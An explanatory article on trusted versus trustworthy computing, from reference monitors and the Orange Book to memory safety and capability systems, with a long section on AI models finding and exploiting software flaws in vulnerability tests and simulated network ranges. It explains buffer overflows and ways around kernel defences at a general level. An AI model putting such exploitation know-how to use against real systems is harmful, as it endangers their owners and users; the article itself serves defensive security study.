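# Trusted and trustworthy computing: designing computer systems to resist capable attackers, including advanced AI

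## What trusted and trustworthy mean

Trustworthy computing is the part of computer security concerned with building hardware and software that people have good reason to rely on, even when a skilled attacker is working against them. Much of it goes back to the early 1970s, when the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one large computer. The same ideas now apply to phones, bank systems, hospital records and data centres, and they have become more urgent because AI systems can find and exploit software flaws. Security engineers distinguish between *trusted* and *trustworthy*, which mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English. A component is trusted if the system's security depends on it, and trustworthy if there is good reason to rely on it.

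### The doctor who holds the records

The US Department of Defense defined a trusted component as "one which can break the security policy". Ross Anderson (2003) adopted this sense in *\`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* and illustrated it with a patient who wants her medical records kept private. Her doctor is trusted because he has access to the records and could leak them to the press through carelessness or malice. This is true whether she has a warm feeling about him or he is the only doctor on the island. An honest stranger who has never seen the records is not trusted in this sense. Anderson's military example was a mail guard that lets mail pass from a Secret network to a Top Secret one but not back. The guard is trusted because, if it fails, mail can pass from the Top Secret network to the Secret one.

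"Trustworthy" is harder to define. In *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020), a chapter of his textbook, Anderson follows the National Security Agency in calling a component trustworthy if it won't fail. In *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (2006), Gollmann recalls a slightly different usage from the 1980s, which required evidence that the component could not fail. Neumann's *Reflections on System Trustworthiness* (2007) likewise ties the word to a logical basis for confidence that a system will meet its critical requirements. A definition that requires evidence is more useful, because people can ask for the evidence in advance, without waiting to see whether the component fails.

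The two properties are independent. A doctor who has access to a patient's records, works under an audit of every file he opens, and has kept confidences for thirty years is both trusted and trustworthy. Anderson's textbook example of someone trusted but not trustworthy is an NSA employee caught selling cryptographic keys to a foreign diplomat. A discreet retired physician with no access to the patient's records is trustworthy but not trusted, and her discretion does not protect the records unless she is given access. A gossip with no access is neither, and poses no threat to the patient's privacy. Similarly, a badly written game that can reach neither the network nor anyone's files cannot leak those files.

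The danger therefore comes from components that are trusted but not trustworthy. A designer can either gather better evidence about such a component, up to mathematical proof, or take away its access so that its failure no longer matters. The second approach underlies the principle of least authority, which descends from the "least privilege" that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in the 1970s.

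Some writers use these words differently. The National Academies' *Glossary*, from a 1991 report on computer security, defines trust as the belief that a system meets its specifications, so calling a system "trusted" is praise. Harbison (1997), in *Trusting in computer systems*, argued by contrast that trust is a substitute for knowledge, and that people trust where they cannot check. Gollmann advised avoiding the word where a more precise one exists.

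Two commercial names have added to the confusion, and neither is evidence that a given machine is trusted or trustworthy. "Trusted computing" is the industry's name for a particular design promoted by an alliance that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM. As a PC starts up, a security chip, now called a Trusted Platform Module or TPM, stores a fingerprint of the hardware and software. The chip can withhold certain keys unless the fingerprint matches an approved one, and it can certify the fingerprint to a remote party (attestation). The design also included hardware isolation of memory, although EFF's *Trusted Computing* (2003) pointed out that rewritten software could achieve many of the same benefits. Anderson's complaint was about whose policy the machine enforces, because such a PC becomes more trustworthy to software vendors and film studios and less trustworthy to its owner. "Trustworthy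 Computing" was the name of a 2002 Microsoft initiative. Anderson treated it as Microsoft's term for the same chip-based scheme, but exindex's *Why You Should Distrust "Trusted Computing"* describes it as a wider framework that contained the scheme, which fits Microsoft's use of the name better.

### Policy, threat model and trusted computing base

A trusted person or system betrays that trust by breaking the *security policy*, which states who may read, change or use what. Anderson's textbook gives two examples. In a hospital, nurses may see the records of any patient their department has cared for in the previous 90 days. In a bank, credits must equal debits in every transaction, and two managers must authorise anything above $1,000,000. A policy can be wrong even when it is enforced correctly. When airport screeners let the September 2001 hijackers through with knives, they were following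 the rules, which then permitted blades of up to three inches.

A policy also has to hold against a particular attacker, and the *threat model* describes what that attacker can do, reach and spend. The field's founding document, James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972; no connection with Ross Anderson's work), responded to a change of threat model. It reported the findings of a panel convened by the US Air Force. Most military computers then served people who all held the same clearance, so the attacker was an outsider, whom the Air Force could deal with through guards, locks and coded communications. Now the Air Force wanted users with no clearance and users with Top Secret clearance to write and run their own programs on the same machine, so the attacker might be a legitimate user with a compiler. The panel found that commercial systems could not withstand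 such an attacker, because their designers had assumed that any violation would be accidental. An adequately protected computer could become insecure, with no change to the machine, once the wrong person had an account.

Once the policy and the attacker are written down, one can list everything that has to work. Engineers call that list the *trusted computing base*, or TCB. Gollmann quotes the Pentagon's definition, which covers all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce the policy. He says of the name that TCBs "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it". In practice, the list also has to include parts that were not designed for protection. On an ordinary computer, the *kernel* is the part of the operating system that runs with full privilege and keeps programs apart. If a printer driver runs inside the kernel, a bug in it can overwrite the code that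 checks passwords, so the driver belongs to the TCB even though nobody gave it a security job.

*Assurance* is the evidence that a system meets its security claims. James Anderson's panel had little faith in getting it from "tiger teams", people hired to try to break into a system. The results depend on who is on the team, and fixing the holes they find gives no reason to think that they found all of them. Even if a team fails to get in, the security of the system is still unknown, though as far as the panel knew, no team had failed yet. Break-in tests can show that a system is untrustworthy, but showing that it is trustworthy takes an argument about how it is built.

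### The reference monitor

The panel's proposal for such an argument was the *reference monitor*, the idea that the computer checks every access against a table of permissions. The table has a row for every active party, such as a user or a running program, and a column for every thing a party might access, such as a file, a device or another program. Each cell lists what that party may do to that thing: read, write, execute or nothing. The hardware and software that do the checking must meet three requirements.

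The table and the checking code must be tamper-proof. If a user's program can alter either, an attacker can give himself permission, and whatever he does will then pass the checks.

The computer must always invoke the security mechanisms. If a group of programs is exempt, perhaps for speed, those programs can do anything. The panel therefore concluded that they become part of the security apparatus and have to satisfy the other requirements themselves.

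The mechanisms must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A large, complicated mechanism might happen to be tamper-proof and always invoked, but nobody could know that it was. Small size makes it possible to gather the evidence that a trusted system needs to become trustworthy, although, unlike the other requirements, it does not directly stop an attacker.

The panel tried the test on a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a bounds register, which confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory and so acted as a reference monitor of sorts. But a program that wanted to read a file or print had to call the operating system's supervisor, which did the work with the bounds check mostly switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the supervisor as part of the checking mechanism would bring the mechanism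 to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken in. The panel said much the same was true of every other system on the market. Current general-purpose kernels are larger still. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, though any one machine uses only part of it.

The panel said the scheme did not cover correct identification of users, physical security, protection of communication lines, or the correct working of hardware. It thought hardware faults had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents, a judgement that is less sound now that attackers know how to cause such faults on purpose. It also worried about the people and tools that produce the software. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, could insert a backdoor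 into software whose design was flawless, so somebody had to certify the compiler or independently check its output.

### Turning reliance into evidence

A purchasing officer choosing between two products needs a way to compare their security, which a design principle does not provide. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), written by a member of the 1972 panel, traces how the US government moved from paying for the development of secure systems towards evaluating the ones that companies sold. The result was the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), first issued in 1983 and known from its cover as the Orange Book. It sorted products into classes, from D for minimal protection up to A1. Most steps up required more security features and more evidence that they worked. The last step, from B3 to A1, added no features but required stronger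 evidence, including a formal specification of the top-level design, written in mathematical notation. The Orange Book included the panel's three requirements in its concept of a TCB, which had to resist tampering and circumvention and be small enough for systematic analysis.

The scheme was aimed mainly at makers of large centralised systems who sold to the military. The National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991) called it "only an interim stage". Harbison objected to the concept itself. The Orange Book used "trusted" for systems that had passed an examination, as if trust came from knowledge, and he argued that this usage can lead to violations of a system's policy. This could happen when a buyer reads "trusted" as "safe" and gives the product access it should not have.

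The Orange Book's successor, the Common Criteria (2022), is an international standard that separates a product's features from the evidence for them. The vendor writes down what the product claims to do, and the evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thoroughly the evaluators checked those claims. A product can therefore earn a high level even if it claims little. The levels also differ in the attacker they assume. At EAL2 the evaluators check for resistance to an attacker with "basic" attack potential, at EAL5 to a moderate attacker, and at EAL6 and EAL7 to a strong one. According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line.

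Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher who blogs as microkerneldude, attacked the whole approach in *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (2008). Evaluation at the top level cost $10,000 per line of code by the industry's estimate, he wrote, and what the buyer got was a stamp of approval and "no security guarantee whatsoever". He compared it to ISO 9000, the family of standards that certifies a company's procedures and leaves the quality of its products to follow, or not. Heiser had something to sell. He was writing for OK Labs, whose OKL4 kernel could be as small as 20,000 lines, and he promised mathematical proof about the actual code instead. (At his own figure, an EAL7 evaluation of those 20,000 lines would have come to $200 million.)

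Heiser's commercial motive doesn't make him wrong, and his criticism can be checked against the 2022 edition of the standard. EAL7, called "formally verified design and tested", requires a formal model of selected security policies, a formal specification of what the product does, a formal presentation of the high-level design and a formal demonstration that these correspond. It also requires complete independent testing and a search for vulnerabilities that assumes a strong attacker. A factory audit contains no such evidence about the product, so the comparison with ISO 9000 goes too far. For the code, however, EAL7 requires implementation-level tests and a complete mapping from the design, but no proof. Heiser was right on this narrower point, since a programmer's slip that the tests miss can survive an EAL7 evaluation. The point also mattered most for his alternative, which the seL4 kernel,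 a product of his own research circle, later went a long way towards delivering.

EAL7 is still the top level, and it keeps its name in ISO (2025), the final draft of the next edition, since published as ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). Evaluation at every level has a further limit, because "system" can mean a chip, the chip with its operating system and applications, or all of that together with staff and customers. Ross Anderson observes that evaluators mostly look at the chip, while a business's survival depends on the whole, including the people. He has seen products with certified hardware fail badly as soon as a particular application ran on them.

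### Arguments from first principles

Heiser's promise is an example of what one can call first-principles security, which means deducing from a design and a list of assumptions that a stated property holds. This reasoning doesn't rely on a vendor's reputation or the absence of known attacks. James Anderson's panel had already outlined the approach, which was to prove that an abstract model of the system is secure and then show that the real system matches the model.

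The bounds register makes a small example. Suppose the property is that program X cannot read program Y's memory. The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. The processor compares every memory access by X with the bounds register and refuses any access outside it.
2. Only the kernel can change the register.
3. Whenever X runs, the kernel has set the register to a region that contains none of Y's memory.
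4. The kernel never fetches Y's data on X's behalf.

If all four premises are true, the property holds for every program that could be written in place of X, including attacks that nobody has thought of. No amount of break-in testing can establish that. Such an argument fails for GCOS III. The first premise held, but the fourth was untenable because the supervisor did many kinds of work for user programs with the check switched off.

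The conclusion is only ever as good as the premises. If the deduction is valid, the property can fail only when at least one assumption is false, so for assumptions A₁ to Aₙ

P(property fails) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + … + P(Aₙ is false).

If a guarantee depends on ten assumptions and there is a 1 per cent doubt about each, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90 per cent, which is respectable but well short of certainty. Even this estimate is too optimistic if the doubts are based on experience with accidents, because an attacker studies the assumptions and targets the weakest.

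The wording of the property leaves some assumptions unstated. "Cannot read" in the example means that X cannot fetch Y's data from memory. X may still be able to work out Y's secret by timing a shared operation, even if all four premises are true. The threat model and the policy can also contain unstated assumptions. The threat model may omit a thief who tampers with the hardware, and the policy may permit what it was meant to prevent. Heiser's claim that only proof about the code gives a guarantee needs the same qualification, since such a proof still assumes a correct processor and a specification that matches what people intended.

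A valid argument for a system's security remains useful even after an attack succeeds. The attack shows that at least one assumption on a finite list was false, and engineers can find out which one and either make it hold or stop relying on it. Without such an argument, the maker learns only about the one flaw the attacker used.

### Memory safety

The most familiar reason such an assumption turns out false is a programming mistake in handling memory. A computer's memory is a row of numbered cells, and a *pointer* is a value that identifies the cell where a piece of data begins. The *instruction set* is the list of operations that software can have the processor perform. On conventional processors, it treats a pointer as a plain number, so a program can add to it or subtract from it and then access whatever is at the resulting address. The number doesn't record how long the piece of data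 is or whether it still exists.

In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a reserved stretch of memory than it can hold. Suppose a program reserves 64 cells for a user's name and copies in whatever arrives from the network without checking the length. If someone sends 200 cells of data, the last 136 overwrite whatever the program had stored next to the reserved space. In many programs, that neighbouring data has included a return address, which is where the processor continues after finishing its current piece of work. An attacker who chooses the 200 cells carefully can replace this address with another. When the copying routine finishes, the processor jumps to the attacker's chosen address, and the attacker can then steer the program and use every permission it has.

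A 1972-style bounds register does not prevent the overflow, because it only keeps programs out of each other's memory and the overflow stays within the program's own. The hardware checks each access and correctly approves it. If the program is the kernel, the consequences are far worse, because the attacker can then rewrite the table of permissions, and the reference monitor is no longer tamper-proof.

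*Memory safety* rules this out. A memory-safe program accesses only the memory it is allowed to use. Spatial safety means that every access stays within the bounds of the piece of data the pointer was meant for, which the overflow violates. Temporal safety means that the program never follows an old pointer to memory it has handed back for reuse. If the same cells now hold someone else's password, following that pointer reads the password, even though the address is within range. Languages such as Java and Rust prevent most of these mistakes, through checks while the program runs or by rejecting the program when it is compiled. C and C++ rely on the programmer to avoid them, and the major operating-system kernels are written mostly in C.

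## How AI attackers change the calculation

Most large programs written in C probably contain memory-safety mistakes that nobody has found. Until recently, a skilled person needed days or weeks to find one and write an *exploit*, which turns the mistake into a working attack. Few people could do this, which protected a lot of software, although no designer had counted on that. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published evidence that an AI system could do much of this work for the price of computer time.

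### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several weeks of tests on a model that Anthropic did not plan to release generally. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and either reported a flaw with a demonstration or reported none. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most promising, such as files that handle raw data from the internet.

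The targets included the Linux, FreeBSD and OpenBSD operating systems, web browsers, cryptography libraries and FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The team also examined closed-source products, after the model reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled programs. The team reported previously unknown flaws, with exploits, in every major operating system and browser.

Most of the flaws the team described were memory-safety errors, and they varied in seriousness. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD lets a remote attacker crash the machine. Years of automated testing had missed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, but the team thought it would be hard to exploit. The worst of the published cases was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server, which gives an attacker with no account complete control of the server. The model found and exploited it with no human help after the initial request.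 This flaw has since been re-tested on CHERI, a memory-safe processor design.

Memory-safe languages would not have prevented every flaw on the list. One was in a virtual machine monitor (the software that keeps cloud customers' workloads apart) written in a memory-safe language. The mistake was in code that bypasses the language's checks, as such software must do in places to interact with hardware. The model also found logic errors, where the code breaks no memory rule but does something its designers never intended, such as letting a user log in without a password.

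The team confirmed memory errors with Address Sanitizer, which stops a program when it touches memory it shouldn't, so an invented flaw doesn't trigger it. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 proved real. There is no such test for logic errors. Anthropic hired professional reviewers to check the severity ratings in 198 reports, and they agreed exactly with the model in 89 per cent of them. From this the team estimated that it had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. That estimate is weaker than the individual findings because Anthropic sent reviewers the reports that looked most severe, not a random sample. Outsiders could check few of the findings in April, since developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws.

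About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the crash. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but no one could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer price. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. In one of the harder cases, turning published Linux flaws into full control of a machine took less than a day and cost less than $2,000.

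Mythos Preview had improved most clearly at writing exploits. In a Firefox test, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so these were not complete attacks on a real browser. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen public and private benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months.

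### Friction and hard barriers

Many operating system defences leave flaws in place and make them harder to exploit. Carlini and colleagues warned that defences whose value comes "primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" may weaken considerably, because tedious work doesn't slow a model down. They gave W^X and KASLR as examples of hard barriers that remain important. W^X allows a region of memory to be writable or executable but never both. KASLR loads the kernel at a random address, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting.

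KASLR is an odd choice because it protects the kernel only while the address stays secret, and the same assessment reports several ways around it. In some cases the model used a second flaw to read the address, and in another the kernel revealed an address by design. W^X is stricter because the processor will not run code that an attacker has written into a data area, however often he tries. But an attacker can often reuse code that is already executable, as the FreeBSD exploit did. Each defence blocks one method of attack, but neither lets us conclude, as the bounds register does, that program X cannot read program Y's memory whatever X does.

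Friction still had some value in April, though. The model found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had exploited none of them. The team attributed this to Linux's layered defences. The model did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, combining two, three or four flaws to take full control in nearly a dozen cases. FreeBSD was easier to exploit, partly because it did not randomise the kernel's address and because another standard protection happened not to cover the faulty code.

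### Attacks on whole networks

An attacker usually wants something beyond a single program, such as a company's research files. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must work through. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The range had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

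A newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts by May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, although the estimate for the longest tasks is based on only six tasks.

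These networks could be criticized as easy targets, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. They did not deliberately include an attack path. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research and has separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research domain.

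AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

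Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' stronger password protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. AISI had intended the models to break into some outer machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach the protected services directly. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since larger budgets, better tools or human guidance might improve them.

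The test concerned the approach of securing ordinary Windows machines by surrounding them with more controls. This approach leaves Windows in the TCB, along with whatever else the network's administrators depend on. AISI has not reported a comparable test on a system built around a very small TCB, so Zero Energy is evidence against relying on the conventional approach but only indirect evidence for using a very small TCB.

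Restricting access to the best models delays the spread of these abilities only briefly. In July 2026, AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

### The penalty on large trusted computing bases

Long before these results, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that computing rested on "insecurable foundations" and that sophisticated attacks would become commodities. Their example was Stuxnet, sophisticated malware that less skilled attackers reused once its workings were understood. The danger is greater because a program that breaks into one computer can break into a million more with almost no extra effort, often using the victims' own machines, whereas a burglar has to spend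 time on every house.

Suppose an attacker pays F once to find a flaw and write the exploit, and c for each of N victims, where c is close to zero. The average cost per victim is F/N + c. If each victim is worth $1,000 to him, an exploit that costs $200,000 pays for itself after 200 victims, and one that costs $2,000 pays for itself after two. Cheaper discovery therefore makes it worthwhile to attack software that previously had too few users to be a target. The search for flaws was already being automated when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge for fully automatic attack and defence systems in 2016 (some accounts say 2018), but the automation now works better on real software.

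Security engineer Dino Dai Zovi argued that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, which he assumes rather than measures, unnecessary *attack surface* (the parts of a system that an attacker can reach) becomes that much more of a liability. He concluded that defenders should "prioritize reducing attack surface and trusted computing bases". Ryan Hurst, who quotes him in *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, agrees with the conclusion but points out that the principle dates from the 1970s. Hurst says organisations could put off shrinking an oversized trusted computing base when they had five years to do it, but can't when they have six months.

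Some arithmetic shows why size matters so much. Suppose one TCB has 20 million lines and another has 10,000, and both contain 0.1 exploitable flaws per thousand lines. Assume also that the flaws are independent, repairs introduce no new ones, and an attacker needs only one. The large TCB then has about 2,000 flaws and the small one about 1. If defenders remove 90 per cent of them, the expected number left is 200 in the large TCB and 0.1 in the small one. When the expected number left is λ, the chance that none is left is e^−λ.

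If an attacker then finds each surviving flaw with probability q, his chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−qλ). In the lower rows of the table, q is 100 times higher, an increase at the top of Dai Zovi's range.

| | 20 million lines | 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Expected flaws at the start | 2,000 | 1 |
| Expected flaws after removing 90% | 200 | 0.1 |
| Chance that none remains | about 0 | 90% |
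| Attacker's chance of success if q = 0.1% | 18% | 0.01% |
| Attacker's chance of success if q = 1% | 86% | 0.1% |
| Attacker's chance of success if q = 10% | almost 100% | 1% |

The weak attacker in the fourth row usually fails against both systems, which is roughly why an organisation could rely on a large TCB for decades. The strong attacker in the last row almost always gets into the large system and almost never into the small one. Defenders would have to remove 99.995 per cent of the large system's flaws to give it the same 90 per cent chance as the small one of being free of flaws.

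The flaw rate in this example is invented, and real flaws are not so simple. They cluster, attackers can't reach some of them, and on Linux the model often needed several at once. Still, the large system would need a flaw rate 2,000 times lower to do as well as the small one, and nothing suggests that large systems are written with that much more care. A stronger objection is that shrinking the TCB doesn't eliminate the other code. A printer driver keeps all its bugs when engineers move it out of the kernel, but an attacker who exploits one then gets only the printer, not the whole machine.

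### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can buy the same models. Carlini and colleagues expect a rough transition, but think defenders will benefit more in the end, as they did from *fuzzers*, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. In *The 'Mythos Moment'*, a security researcher who blogs as profserious says practitioners still think defenders have a structural advantage, because they own the systems and can run AI inside them. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers tried this on their own research platform. Models may also help write machine-checked proofs, which leave attackers fewer flaws to look for.

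This objection weakens the table, which assumes that an attacker's discoveries are independent of the defender's. If both use the same model, a defender who searches first removes the flaws the attacker would have found. This seems to have happened with curl, a library for transferring data over networks. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed the earlier tools. But this protection lasts only until a better model arrives or someone adds new code. Large systems get a lot of new code, so their owners have to keep searching, whereas the owners of 10,000 lines of stable code might finish.

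Finding a flaw protects no one until someone repairs it. profserious thinks repair is now the bottleneck, and the tiny share of Anthropic's findings that developers had patched by April supports this view. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was while many machines still lack the update. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as promising and turned more than half of those into ways of taking control. Automated systems can also help with repair. profserious recounts that in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven such systems searched 54 million lines of code, found most of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched most of those. Someone must still install each patch on every affected machine, including those whose owners have forgotten them.

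It is also unclear how much of the jump in discovered vulnerabilities came from the new model. Researchers gave eight smaller, cheaper models the code containing the best known of the flaws Anthropic found, and all eight detected it. Their task was much easier, because someone had already picked out the relevant code from a very large amount. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so the rise may be due as much to spending as to the model's skill. If older or smaller models can do the work, that is hardly reassuring, because attackers can get those models more easily.

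Other sceptics doubt that the change is radical. A specialist in cataloguing vulnerabilities objected in *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* that Anthropic had extrapolated its "thousands" from 198 reviews and that the model could not exploit several of the flaws Anthropic advertised. Both points are correct, but the FreeBSD exploit was public, and the specialist allowed that the Linux chains would be impressive if real. The specialist was also writing in April, when AISI had results only from weakly defended networks. Zero Energy has since partly removed that reason for doubt.

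Attacks on real organisations give the sceptics better support. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. It found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they used familiar weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's review year began through public-facing applications, remote services, phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. A smaller kernel does not stop an employee from typing her password into a fake website. The damage then depends on how much access her account gives the thief.

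## Giving each program only the authority it needs

On most computers, any program an employee starts can do whatever her account can do. If she opens a card game, it can read her mail, delete her files or send copies of them to a stranger. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, pointed out that Solitaire needs only to draw in its window, receive her clicks and write to one file to save her score. With just those rights, a hijacked Solitaire could spoil the game or falsify the score, but it couldn't reach her mail or other files.

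### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the classic statement of this idea. It lists eight design principles, two of which restate requirements for the reference monitor. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small and simple, and *complete mediation* means checking every access to every object.

*Least privilege* means that every program and every user should have only the rights their job requires. *Fail-safe defaults* means that they start with no access and receive rights one by one. This makes an administrator's mistakes easier to notice, because somebody complains when the system refuses a legitimate request, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until the data is gone. *Least common mechanism* means sharing as little machinery as possible between users, and *psychological acceptability*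 means making protection easy enough that people use it correctly. *Open design* means not relying on the design being secret, and *separation of privilege* means requiring two parties to agree to a dangerous action.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become standard security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not been widely adopted. But organisations mostly apply least privilege to people. They might deny an accountant access to the personnel files and still let every program she runs inherit all her rights.

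Later writers often prefer the term "least authority", because a program can affect things indirectly as well as through its own permissions. A program without permission to write to the payroll file still has authority over it if the program can get a payroll service to write any line to the file.

### Access lists and capabilities

Windows and Unix control access to files mainly with *access control lists*. Each file has a list of the accounts that may use it, and when a program asks for the file by name, the system checks whether the account running the program is on the list. The program never has to state which of its rights it is using. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this *ambient authority* and compares it to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for the right people.

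In an *object-capability* system, a program can use only the references that it starts with, receives from other programs or gets by creating something new. Each reference, or capability, both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it, and the program can't forge one. Peterson and colleagues trace the approach to work by Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. Norm Hardy, an architect of the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, summarized it as "don't separate designation from authority" (quoted in Habitat Chronicles, 2017).

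Suppose Alice's program calls a sorting routine to put 500 names in order, and an attacker has tampered with the routine. With access lists, the routine runs under Alice's account. When it tries to delete her thesis, the operating system correctly checks that Alice is allowed to delete the file, then deletes it.

In a capability system, Alice's program gives the routine only a reference to the list of names. The routine can still scramble the names, drop some or never finish, but it can't delete the thesis or send the names to the attacker, because it has no reference to the thesis or the network. If Alice's program grants only the right to read the list and has the routine return a new list, the routine can't change the original names either.

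Ordinary Unix supports both styles, as Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro show with two commands for copying a file. The `cp` command receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file that its user, Alice, might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, Alice's command shell opens both files and passes `cat` the open connections, which Unix calls *file descriptors*. `cat` then needs no other access to her files. Unix nevertheless runs both commands with all of Alice's rights, so `cat` has far more authority than it needs.

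The *access matrix*, the table of permissions from the 1972 study, records who has which rights at one moment but not how rights change. An access list is a column of the table (everyone who may use one file), and a list of capabilities is a row (everything one party may use). Textbooks often treat the two as different ways of storing the same table, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro call the Equivalence Myth because of that omission. An access list has to name the parties, so administrators need a fairly stable set of names and generally use people's accounts. Capabilities don't require such names, so each running copy of a program can have its own rights, even if it runs for only a millisecond.

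### The confused deputy

Access lists can fail even when a program needs all the rights it has. In Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), he described how this happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, about eleven years earlier:

1. The operators installed a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it a licence to write any file there, so that it could update its usage statistics in a file called STAT.
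2. The same directory held BILL, the file of customers' billing information.
3. The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
5. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the request.
6. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information.

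Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the operators and the user and had no way to indicate which it was using.

The obvious repairs didn't work. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users were allowed to write there. It couldn't refuse only BILL either, because the directory held other sensitive files and the operators might add more. Tymshare's programmers added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The compiler could also check the user's own permission before opening the file, but according to MIT's lecture notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, an attacker can defeat that check by swapping the file after the check and before the compiler opens it.

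With capabilities, the operators give the compiler a reference to STAT but no licence for the directory. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a reference to one of his own files. He can't pass a reference to BILL because he doesn't have one, and typing its name has no effect because the compiler doesn't look up names. The compiler uses the first reference for statistics and the second for debugging. It has no reference to BILL either, so nobody has to write a rule about billing files.

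This protection disappears if a programmer gives the compiler a reference to the whole directory and lets it look up whatever name the user types. Miller, Yee and Shapiro also acknowledge that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. Capabilities do rule out the common case in which someone gets a deputy to act on a resource that he has no right to use himself.

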